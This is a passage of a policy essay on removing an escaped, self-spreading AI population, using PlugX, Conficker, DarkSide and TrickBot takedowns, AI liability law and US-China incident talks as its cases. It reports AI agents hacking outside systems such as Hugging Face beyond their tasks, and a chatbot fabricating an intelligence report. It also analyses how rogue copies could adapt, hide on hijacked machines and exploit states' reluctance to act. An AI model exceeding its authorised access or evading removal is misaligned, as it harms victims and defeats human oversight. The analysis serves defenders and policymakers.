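In a later case, some defenders did get that authority. PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers, and hackers working for the Chinese state have used it for more than a decade. One variant copies itself onto USB drives and from there onto the next Windows computer. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes outbreaks in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and later in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

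All the samples from those outbreaks contacted a single internet address. In September 2023 two researchers at the French security firm Sekoia took over that address and turned it into a sinkhole, as Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe in *Unplugging PlugX*. It cost them $7, according to The Record. They had expected a few thousand victims, but between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted the server every day, and more than 2.5 million addresses from over 170 countries did so over six months. The daily figure is the better guide to the number of infected computers, because many home connections change address and are counted more than once in the six-month total.

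Aimé and Meslay called the botnet "dead" because its makers no longer controlled it. But the worm was still active, and anyone who took over the address or could intercept traffic to it could send commands to every infected machine.

One of those commands made PlugX delete itself. Sekoia could have sent it to every infected computer, but running commands on strangers' computers is legally risky, so the firm offered the method to national authorities and let them decide whether to use it. By December 2024, operations in ten countries had sent 59,475 disinfection commands to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. That is about 6% of the number of addresses that had been contacting the server each day. The command also doesn't clean infected USB drives, which can reinfect a cleaned computer.

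The United States acted through the courts. The Department of Justice's public *Affidavit in Support of an Application* sets out the FBI's reasoning. An agent swore it by telephone before a federal magistrate judge. Federal rules let one judge authorise remote searches across the country when a computer crime has damaged machines in five or more judicial districts. With a warrant, the FBI and French police waited for an infected computer to contact the server, requested its address to confirm that it was in the United States, and sent the delete command. The FBI had already tested the command to confirm that it did not affect the owner's own files. No defendant took part, and the owners learned of the operation afterwards from their internet providers.

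The FBI obtained nine consecutive 14-day warrants, from 28 August 2024 to 3 January 2025, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. That averages about 33 a day. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. In December the FBI told the judge that machines were being cleaned at a "consistent rate" and that numerous infected ones remained. The daily number should have been falling if the operation had been close to finishing.

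So a government can delete a program from thousands of privately owned computers without a trial, but the operation took months and only a small minority of the affected countries took part. Even if a program has no rights, the owner of the machine does, and each country protects those rights differently.

The American procedure might also fit a rogue AI less well than it fitted PlugX. It applies to investigations under a section of the hacking law that covers people who knowingly transmit harmful code or intentionally break into a computer. The FBI could attribute PlugX to a group of hackers. If copies of an AI were spreading on nobody's orders, a judge would have to decide whether anyone had committed that crime. Investigators could argue that somebody must have released the AI, and a frightened judge would probably find a reason to approve the operation, but no court has ruled on the question.

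The US government may also get help from private firms. President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August 2026 ordering a programme in which vetted companies would hack foreign criminal networks under government control. The programme is not yet publicly operational and its legal basis is unsettled, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational*. It is unclear whether an AI population with no criminals behind it would count as a criminal network.

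### Programs that could not adapt

Neither case shows how quickly defenders could remove something that resists removal. PlugX depended on one fixed address and responded to a delete command that its own developers had written. The FBI also relied on secrecy. It asked the court to seal the papers because the hackers could change the malware if they learned of the operation. Copies of a rogue AI that noticed others disappearing could change how they communicate within hours, without help from hackers, and they would have no reason to keep a delete command.

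The early months of Conficker are a better guide to an adaptive opponent, because its programmers were still improving it. When defenders blocked the 250 domain names it generated each day, the programmers raised the number to 50,000, which took them little effort and multiplied the defenders' work by 200. They lost interest after five months, and the improvements stopped. An AI population that could make such changes itself would not have stopped for that reason.

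Other differences make the record too pessimistic. A capable AI model takes up gigabytes of memory and keeps the processor busy, so a computer's owner is more likely to notice it than a small, old worm. The abandoned worms also caused so little harm that hardly anyone was in a hurry to remove them. Defenders could see nearly every machine infected with Conficker, but few people cared, so its 2% a month isn't a forecast for a population that frightened governments. Conficker does show that a program can survive for six years after discovery without intelligence or a human operator, if nobody makes a serious effort to remove it.

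### People who remain within reach

A rogue AI population would still involve people. Somebody developed the model, somebody may have released it or lost control of it, companies rent out the servers, and the AI might pay individuals for jobs it cannot do itself, such as passing an identity check or plugging in hardware.

Paid helpers give defenders back some of what they lose when there is nobody to arrest. Police can question a helper, seize his phone and persuade him to keep working for the AI while he reports on it. He may be hard to prosecute, because most of the relevant crimes require knowledge and he may honestly believe that his client is an ordinary company, but he can still serve as a witness. Hosting companies are in a similar position. Renting a server to an unknown customer is not a crime, but pleading ignorance becomes much harder after a warning from the police. An AI population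 that runs entirely on hijacked machines would not need paid helpers or hosting companies.

Most of the argument in the autumn of 2026 was about the developers. During the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and later Google, had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and American lawyers disagreed about whether anyone had committed a crime. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the main federal hacking law, the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a prosecutor has to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at these companies had asked an agent to attack anybody. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the current CFAA to deal with these hacks.

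Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the published accounts of the hacks would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He also said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit criminal cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He recommended strict liability for developers, under which a victim would not have to prove fault.

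Some lawyers think the present law could go further. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) was already discussing in August whether the incidents could expose the companies to liability under the CFAA. The act does contain a recklessness offence, but the recklessness applies to the damage, and the break-in itself must still be intentional. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, has a better argument. The first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it, but after several incidents no company can say that. This seems right about what companies now know in general, but it is less clear that knowing an agent might attack someone amounts to knowingly attacking a particular victim. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubted that a criminal case would succeed (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal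 gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should spend its resources on people who build models to commit crimes (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). He ruled out punishing someone who "created something lawfully" that a criminal then altered and spread. That would protect the developer of an open-weight model in the case that matters most here, where someone else has modified the model and let it loose.

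A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the CFAA to close part of the gap. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises its two main provisions. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. A rogue AI population has no operator by definition, so the first provision could apply only to whoever started it. The second could apply to a developer who had lost all control, because it concerns precautions taken earlier. It would be hard to enforce abroad, however. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, and an American prosecutor would have as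 much trouble reaching their executives as reaching the leader of LockBit.

Civil cases have moved faster, since they don't require proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's hacking law over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on a state rule, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, also accusing it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

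Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation and cites an incident with about 700 agents, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court counted one violation per agent, that incident would cost OpenAI $1.75 million. By Becker's reasoning, a penalty that small would hardly change how a company as large as OpenAI runs its tests. The injunction Bonta is also seeking could matter more.

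Liability of this kind works mainly before a population exists, by giving developers a reason to contain their agents. It does not remove copies that are already running, and it could even slow their removal, because a company whose executives risk prison has a reason to keep quiet about an escape while it tries to fix the problem alone. If the population doubled every ten days, two weeks of silence would leave defenders with more than two and a half times as many copies to find. Ohm told the Senate hearing that no American law requires AI companies to report hacking or misuse of their most advanced models. A reporting duty, with lighter penalties for companies that report at once, would probably help defenders more than longer prison sentences would.

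## Whether any state would shelter a rogue AI

LockBit's suspected leader stayed free because he was in Russia. A rogue AI population has no such leader, but each copy runs on a machine, and nearly every machine is in some country. If the government there refused to act, defenders abroad could know a server's exact address and have no lawful way to switch it off. Russia has protected hackers this way for years, so the reasons a government might do it are fairly clear, but most of them apply poorly to software that obeys nobody.

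### What Russia gets from its hackers

A safe haven for criminals is an exchange, usually unspoken. The criminals leave domestic victims alone and occasionally do the authorities a favour. In return, the police don't investigate them and the government doesn't extradite them. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing citizens, so a Russian hacker who stays in the country and on good terms with the security services has little to fear from a foreign warrant.

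There is evidence that some hackers avoid Russian targets and do favours for the Russian state. The ransomware group REvil built its malware to stop if a computer's language settings included Russian or the languages of several other former Soviet countries. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with paying criminals to break into Yahoo. The FSB could disown one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, who was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals. According to the indictment, the officers read the email of journalists and officials, while Belan searched the accounts for credit-card and gift-card numbers.

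The government can also end the arrangement when that serves its interests. In 2021 REvil extorted $11 million from the meat company JBS and then hit up to 1,500 businesses through the software supplier Kaseya, and President Biden pressed President Putin to act. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members and seized more than 426 million roubles and 20 expensive cars. Russian troops were then massing on Ukraine's border, so Russia may have made the arrests to show Washington what good relations could bring. Russia invaded six weeks later, and cooperation on the case ended. Russian courts convicted eight of the men, mainly of payment-card offences. Four got prison terms in October 2024. The other four got five years in June 2025 but were released because they had already spent most of that time in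 custody.

Recorded Future, an American company that tracks hackers, has followed these relationships in its *Dark Covenant* reports. The first, from 2021, distinguishes between direct association with the security services, looser affiliation and tacit agreement. The third, from 2025, describes a move from passive tolerance towards active management. Protection depends on how useful someone is and how much trouble he causes. Russian police made large arrests around the payment service Cryptex, for instance, while senior figures from the gangs Conti and TrickBot, who had better connections, were mostly left alone.

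Max Smeets's book *Ransom War* (2025) studies the ransomware group Conti, whose internal chats leaked after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The chats suggest that a few senior members handled the group's fairly infrequent contact with the Russian state. In one exchange, members discuss obtaining the messages of someone connected to the investigative outlet Bellingcat, apparently because the FSB was interested. The relationship was much looser than a chain of command, and it worked because each side knew how the other could harm it.

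North Korea has little use for independent criminal partners because the state commits the crimes itself. The FBI held it responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. If North Korea obtained a capable model, it would probably run copies under its own officers, and those copies would not be a rogue population because the officers would control them.

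### Whether an AI could keep the bargain

A rogue AI could reach a tacit arrangement with a government without negotiating, by learning from published reports which victims the government wants left alone and avoiding them. It might keep to this rule better than a ransomware gang does, because ransomware developers have trouble controlling their affiliates. In December 2022, a LockBit affiliate attacked a children's hospital in Toronto, and the group had to apologise and give away the decryption tool. Copies of one model with the same instructions would presumably behave more alike than affiliates do.

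But small models break simple rules, as Saxton's did with the garage light. Copies that had run for months would also have different memories, and perhaps different instructions, so a promise from one copy might not bind the rest.

A host needs some way to punish a breach as well. Suppose an operation earns *V* a month, and its members value each month's earnings at δ times those of the month before. If they attack a domestic victim for a one-off gain *G*, the host catches them with probability *p* and then destroys a share *s* of the operation for good. The attack pays only if

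*G* > *p* · *s* · *V* · δ / (1 − δ)

For a gang whose members all live in the country, *s* is close to 1. With δ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.5, both invented for the example, such a gang should pass up any domestic attack worth less than 9.5 months of earnings. A rogue AI population with a tenth of its copies in the country should pass up only those worth less than about one month, because the host can't reach the other nine tenths. Since this population can live anywhere, it needs a haven less than the gang does and has less reason to avoid attacking its host.

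A host could change this by offering something the AI could not easily get elsewhere, most obviously computing power. A place in a data centre would be a large improvement for copies on hijacked household devices, and it would let the host threaten to cut their power. However, the governments most at odds with Washington have few chips to spare. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government short of chips would more likely give them to its own developers.

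### What a government might want from it

Criminal hackers are valuable to a state that shelters them largely because their skills are scarce. If a rogue AI runs on an open-weight model, any government can download the same model. The government could run its own copies, which would follow its instructions behind a firewall, and would have no reason to tolerate copies that don't obey it.

Sheltering a population that spreads by itself would also be dangerous for the host. Earlier self-spreading programs have hit friendly countries and even their makers' own. In May 2017 the ransomware worm WannaCry, which the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, hit computers at Russia's interior ministry and payment systems at Chinese petrol stations. A month later NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence had released against Ukraine, reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. An AI could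 choose its targets more carefully than either program did, but the host would have to trust it to keep doing so as it grew.

Authoritarian governments have a further reason to refuse, because they care a lot about controlling what happens on their networks. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Leaders can say such things without meaning them, but the Chinese government also regulates what chatbots may say, so it has its own reasons to want AI kept under control.

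The case that some state might want a rogue AI anyway depends on what kind of population it is.

| Population | What a government could gain | Must the copies keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of an open-weight model | Stolen passwords and access to hijacked machines | No, it can seize these |
| Copies of a company's secret model | The model's weights | No, one stored copy is enough |
| Copies that mostly harm a rival | Damage to the rival that it never ordered | Yes |

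A government would be most tempted by a rogue AI's weights if they were secret. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called this groundless. If a leading model's output is worth that much trouble, its weights would be worth far more. A government that found an escaped copy on its territory could save the weights and delete the running program. It would then have a strong reason to keep foreign investigators away from the machine and deny that any copy had been there. Other copies in the country could survive weeks longer as a result, even though nobody wanted to protect them.

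A government has a reason to leave a rogue AI population running only if the population mainly hurts a rival. Russia's tolerance of ransomware is partly an example of this, and a government at war or under heavy sanctions has less to lose from angering the victims. It could leave the copies running just by ignoring requests about them. But it would be relying on the copies to keep choosing the same victims, and it could threaten them less effectively than Russia can threaten its hackers. A government therefore seems unlikely to actively protect copies by knowingly keeping them running outside a severe conflict, and even then it probably wouldn't do so for long.

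### Shelter that nobody decides to give

Copies could also survive in a country whose government would prefer to be rid of them but lacks the capacity to remove them. Most of the countries where the PlugX worm was active did not use the command to delete it, but they weren't protecting the worm. Some may have had no legal power to clean private computers, and others may have lacked the staff.

Distrust of the request is harder to fix with money. If American agencies asked China to disconnect several hundred servers, they would have to show why, and good evidence would reveal how they watch Chinese networks, so they would probably send little more than a list of addresses. Chinese officials would see a rival asking them to shut down machines at companies and universities on its word alone. A request in November 2026 would have arrived in the same week as new American limits on China's access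 to AI chips. American officials would be no more trusting if Beijing asked them to disconnect part of a data centre in Virginia.

A government may also suspect that the "rogue AI" is a foreign operation. The model's country of origin would not show who was running it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its American model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, and anyone can run an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Chinese security officials found copies of an American model in their networks and thought the CIA was behind them, they might well leave the copies in place and watch them, as counter-intelligence services do with human spies. The copies would then be in the "monitored" row of the scale of responses while other countries were trying to suppress them.

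A state is more likely to shelter a rogue AI by failing to remove it than by actively protecting it, because passive shelter doesn't require the government to want the AI. The state could take weeks or years to act, and surviving copies could spread back to countries that had removed theirs.

### When an escape looks like an attack

The same uncertainty could have worse effects than a delayed clean-up. If AI agents attacked a country's power grid or military network, its government would have to decide whether another state had sent them. It could have only minutes to do so, according to the American and Chinese researchers in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They took part in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

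Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI's activity was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

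False information has brought nuclear-armed states into confrontation before. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a fake news story from 2016 in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister answered on Twitter with a thinly veiled nuclear threat. A "catalytic" war is one between two states that a third party sets off, and a rogue AI could set one off without intending to.

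In spring 2026, an AI error nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese cargo ship, though no rogue AI was involved. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026) relays a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study the ship, which was in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

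The Huxiu article suggests that this incident led to the US-China agreement on AI incidents, since CNN published on 18 September and the talks opened two days later. But Reuters had already reported plans for the talks on 5 September and linked them to the attack on Hugging Face (*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, in The Jerusalem Post). The near-boarding may still have mattered if officials already knew of it, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

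Jiang's hotline would help only if the other side believed the message. Suppose a victim thinks an attack is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. An innocent government would always say "accident", and a guilty one might say so nine times in ten. The message should then lower the victim's estimate that the attack was deliberate only from 50% to 47%. Evidence that a guilty government would seldom provide, such as the developer's logs or a shutdown the victim can observe, would lower the estimate much further. If a guilty government would provide such evidence only one time in ten, the estimate would fall to 9%. But this evidence exposes secrets, so even an innocent government may hesitate to hand it over.

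### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks of September 2026. Bessent, who led the American side, proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents.

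ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese announcements, which are about three sentences long. The two governments establish a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, promise another exchange, and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while China promises it "in" November.

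On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report, or what should happen after an alert. In September, according to Huxiu, the two sides had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat, and no Chinese body had publicly taken responsibility for the channel.

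It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, as AsiaOne reports it, did not mention the incident channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced a dialogue since.

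The pledge on military decisions goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It could make an AI-launched attack by either military less likely. But it concerns what armed forces allow their systems to do, so it wouldn't restrain a rogue AI population, which no commander controls.

As announced, the channel commits the two governments to very little. Neither has promised to shut down copies on its territory, to say where they are, to preserve evidence or to let the other side check. A government could receive a warning through the channel and do nothing without breaking any published term.

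In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) compares the idea with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Those centres pass on messages about the governments' own weapons, as arms control treaties require. No treaty specifies which AI incidents the United States or China must report, and private companies usually have the information first. Some of the summer's break-ins became known only because the companies disclosed them. One of Reuters' sources said Washington had suggested before the September talks that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information. That might fill part of the gap, but the September announcements did not include it.

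A stronger version has at least been suggested publicly in China. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States define a serious loss of control and report escapes of AI models. It calls for rules on how soon a government must report, what it must share and what follows if it doesn't. Under such an agreement, a government that stayed silent would face consequences. The agreement would still leave open who removes the copies, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

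There is a reasonable argument for starting with a weak channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help officials establish the facts early. They would also make passive shelter less likely, because a request from a known contact in a known format is harder to mistake for a trick.

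Earlier lines of communication between the United States and China have worked poorly. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and Chinese officials refused their calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. Defenders trying to remove copies of a rogue AI could probably tolerate a delay of a few days, but that is far too long for a government deciding whether to strike back against what it thinks is an attack.

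## How high a priority a rogue AI would be

Removing copies of a rogue AI from machines in many countries takes investigators, court orders, money and help from other governments, and agencies have to ration all of these. How much they would commit to dealing with a rogue AI population depends on their other priorities and on how alarming the population looks when someone finds it.

### What moves a threat up the queue

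Two ransomware attacks in May 2021 show how differently governments can respond to similar crimes. On 7 May a group named DarkSide hit Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A week later another group, Conti, hit Ireland's health service, and hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper records. Colonial restarted its pipeline after five days, while the health service needed about four months to restore its systems. Yet DarkSide closed within a week of its attack, while Conti kept operating for another year.

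The Irish attack may well have harmed more people, but the American one put more pressure on a government that could do something about it. Drivers emptied thousands of petrol stations and television crews could film the queues, whereas there is nothing to film when an infostealer copies a million passwords. The FBI named DarkSide as the culprit within three days, so the president could blame a specific group and the Justice Department could pursue it. Ireland also knew who had attacked it, but it has about five million people and no military command that could hack back.

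The size of an operation affects its priority less than one might expect. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that few people outside the security industry are likely to remember, though they had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had used the botnets for hundreds of thousands of attacks, according to 字母榜 (2026), *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

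A rogue AI can become a high priority because it is new, even if it does little damage. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did little economic harm when they attacked Hugging Face, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But that attack and similar incidents have since led to a Senate hearing, a bill, two lawsuits and talks between Washington and Beijing. The same attack by a human gang would probably have led to a police file and a few days of news coverage.

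Officials also act sooner if they believe that waiting will leave them worse off. A deadline such as an election can create that belief, and so can a threat that visibly grows, as a rogue AI population might.

### DarkSide after Colonial Pipeline

DarkSide's affiliates got into Colonial's network with a stolen password for an old remote-access account. The company shut the pipeline down itself to contain the damage and the next day paid 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million at the time. The federal government relaxed the limits on tanker drivers' working hours in 17 states and the capital, and President Biden spoke publicly about the attack on 10 May.

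On 13 May DarkSide told its affiliates that it had lost its website, its payment server and some of its money, and that it was closing because of American pressure. No agency has publicly taken credit for taking down the servers, and some researchers suspected that the group was making an excuse to keep its affiliates' money. Two of the largest Russian-language criminal forums banned ransomware advertisements the same week because the attention was bad for everyone's business.

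On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin. This was 85% of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. The FBI had obtained the private key to the wallet and has never explained how. The department also told its prosecutors to report ransomware cases to a central team in Washington, much as they do with terrorism cases, and in November the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on DarkSide's leaders.

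The people behind DarkSide carried on. A group called BlackMatter appeared in July 2021 with very similar code and closed in November, again blaming pressure from the authorities. By then BlackCat had appeared, and the FBI later linked many of its developers and money launderers to the two earlier groups. In February 2024, two months after the FBI seized BlackCat's website, a BlackCat affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. The attackers took data on about 190 million people, and the company's owner paid a $22 million ransom.

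The Colonial attack was a priority even in Russia for a time. An American official said that one of the suspects the FSB arrested in January 2022 was responsible for it. But as far as is publicly known, no court has convicted anyone of the attack.

DarkSide collapsed largely because people were frightened. Its operators closed the business, and other criminals stopped advertising it. AI copies would have no similar reason to quit. The recovery of the ransom is more relevant to rogue AI, because a population that pays for its servers in cryptocurrency has to keep its private keys somewhere, and investigators who capture a copy might find them.

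### TrickBot before the 2020 election

TrickBot, the botnet that later helped Emotet return, had infected more than a million computers by 2020. American officials feared that criminals would use it to install ransomware on the systems that store voter rolls or report results, so they had to act before the presidential election on 3 November.

Two operations hit TrickBot within a few weeks of each other, apparently without coordination. From 22 September, infected computers received a false settings file that listed each computer's own address as its controller's, so they stopped contacting the real one. Someone also added millions of fake victims to the operators' database. The Washington Post reported that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, was responsible. On 12 October, Microsoft and several partners announced a court order that let them disable TrickBot's servers in the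 United States, and they asked hosting companies abroad to do the same.

For about a week, Microsoft disabled the botnet's servers nearly as fast as the operators added them. It disabled 62 of the 69 servers on its initial list. The operators brought 59 new ones online, which would have restored most of their capacity, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. By 18 October it had taken down 120 of 128, or 94%. Suppressing this one botnet took daily monitoring by one of the world's richest companies.

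No ransomware attack disrupted the vote, though nobody can show that one would have happened without the operation. But the computers were still infected and the operators were still free. At the end of October, American agencies warned hospitals of imminent attacks by the same criminals. TrickBot was sending new spam campaigns by January 2021, and in May the security firm Check Point ranked it the most common malware among its customers. The operation achieved its short-term aim and then stopped, so in the long run it counts as disruption.

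The table compares both cases with a rogue AI population at the time of its discovery.

| What raises priority | DarkSide, 2021 | TrickBot, 2020 | Rogue AI population when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Fuel shortages | Little, but officials feared more | Probably little |
| Critical services | Fuel supply | Elections | Only if copies happen to hit one |
| Novelty and fear | Moderate | Low for the malware, high for the vote | Very high, if people know what it is |
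| Clear culprit | A named gang | A known gang | Perhaps a developer, perhaps nobody |
| Cost of delay | Shortages worsened daily | A fixed deadline | Rises as the population grows |

A rogue AI population could become a high priority because it would be new and delay would be harmful, but only if someone recognised it as a rogue AI population.

### The case for very high priority

The best-known warning comes from Amodei's September essay. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep rising if AI gets more powerful without better safeguards.

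His claim is narrower than many of the headlines about it. He predicts what a swarm could do between March and September 2027 if it were as badly aligned as the agents that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He does not predict that such a swarm will exist. He bases his prediction on two facts. AI now helps to build its successors, which has sped up progress since the summer, and the Hugging Face agents attacked targets nobody had given them and sacrificed themselves for the group.

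Amodei's proposals also focus on prevention. He wants outside evaluators placed in every leading AI company, limits on the pace of development agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at a global agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) covers principles for legislation. A government could adopt all of these measures and still have no plan for a rogue AI population that was already running.

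Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the subject. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan, and that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the rules. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the botnet is possible, since a company about to sell shares also has reasons not to tell investors that products like its own could take over the internet.

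Some security practitioners think the danger is already here on a smaller scale. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel says persistent swarms of AI agents could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, another security firm, adds that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions very quickly could be disruptive.

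A low probability alone would not justify a low priority. If a sceptic gives a 1% chance to a botnet that causes $300 billion of damage, the expected loss is $3 billion, almost a fifth of the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2024. This argument supports only spending that would lower the chance or the damage, and someone could make the same argument for any invented catastrophe by giving it a 1% chance. But there is better evidence for the risk of a rogue AI population than for most invented catastrophes, because researchers have already watched AI agents copy themselves from machine to machine.

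Surveys provide only indirect evidence. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 70% said research on AI safety should get more priority than it did. Of the specific dangers covered in the survey, the spread of false information worried the most respondents. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, and pollsters do not seem to have asked the public or experts how much a government should spend on removing a rogue AI population it had found.

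### What security practitioners replied

Many practitioners thought Amodei was wrong. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, told Sabin that a malicious swarm was "far-fetched." He said anyone can assert endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies, so taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive. She thought it was more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in operational terms.

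Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the most specific objection. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's statement "not a credible warning" because it does not explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. The criticism is fair, especially on persistence, which no experiment has yet tested against defenders.

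Others objected that hardware needs would limit a swarm. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves out and running in the wild, because they need machines that exist almost only in data centres. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs little to run, but an AI swarm depends either on a provider that can cut it off or on computing that someone has to pay for. Lee said this gives defenders a means of control that they have never had over a botnet.

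The need for computing power constrains rogue AIs, but less than Lee and Tait suggest. The worm that Guan and colleagues built did its reasoning on hijacked chips, so it didn't have to pay for them. Criminals have hijacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency for years, and a copy of a rogue AI could use such an account to run in a data centre. Tait's argument also does not rule out a population of weaker models, which can run on a single data-centre chip.

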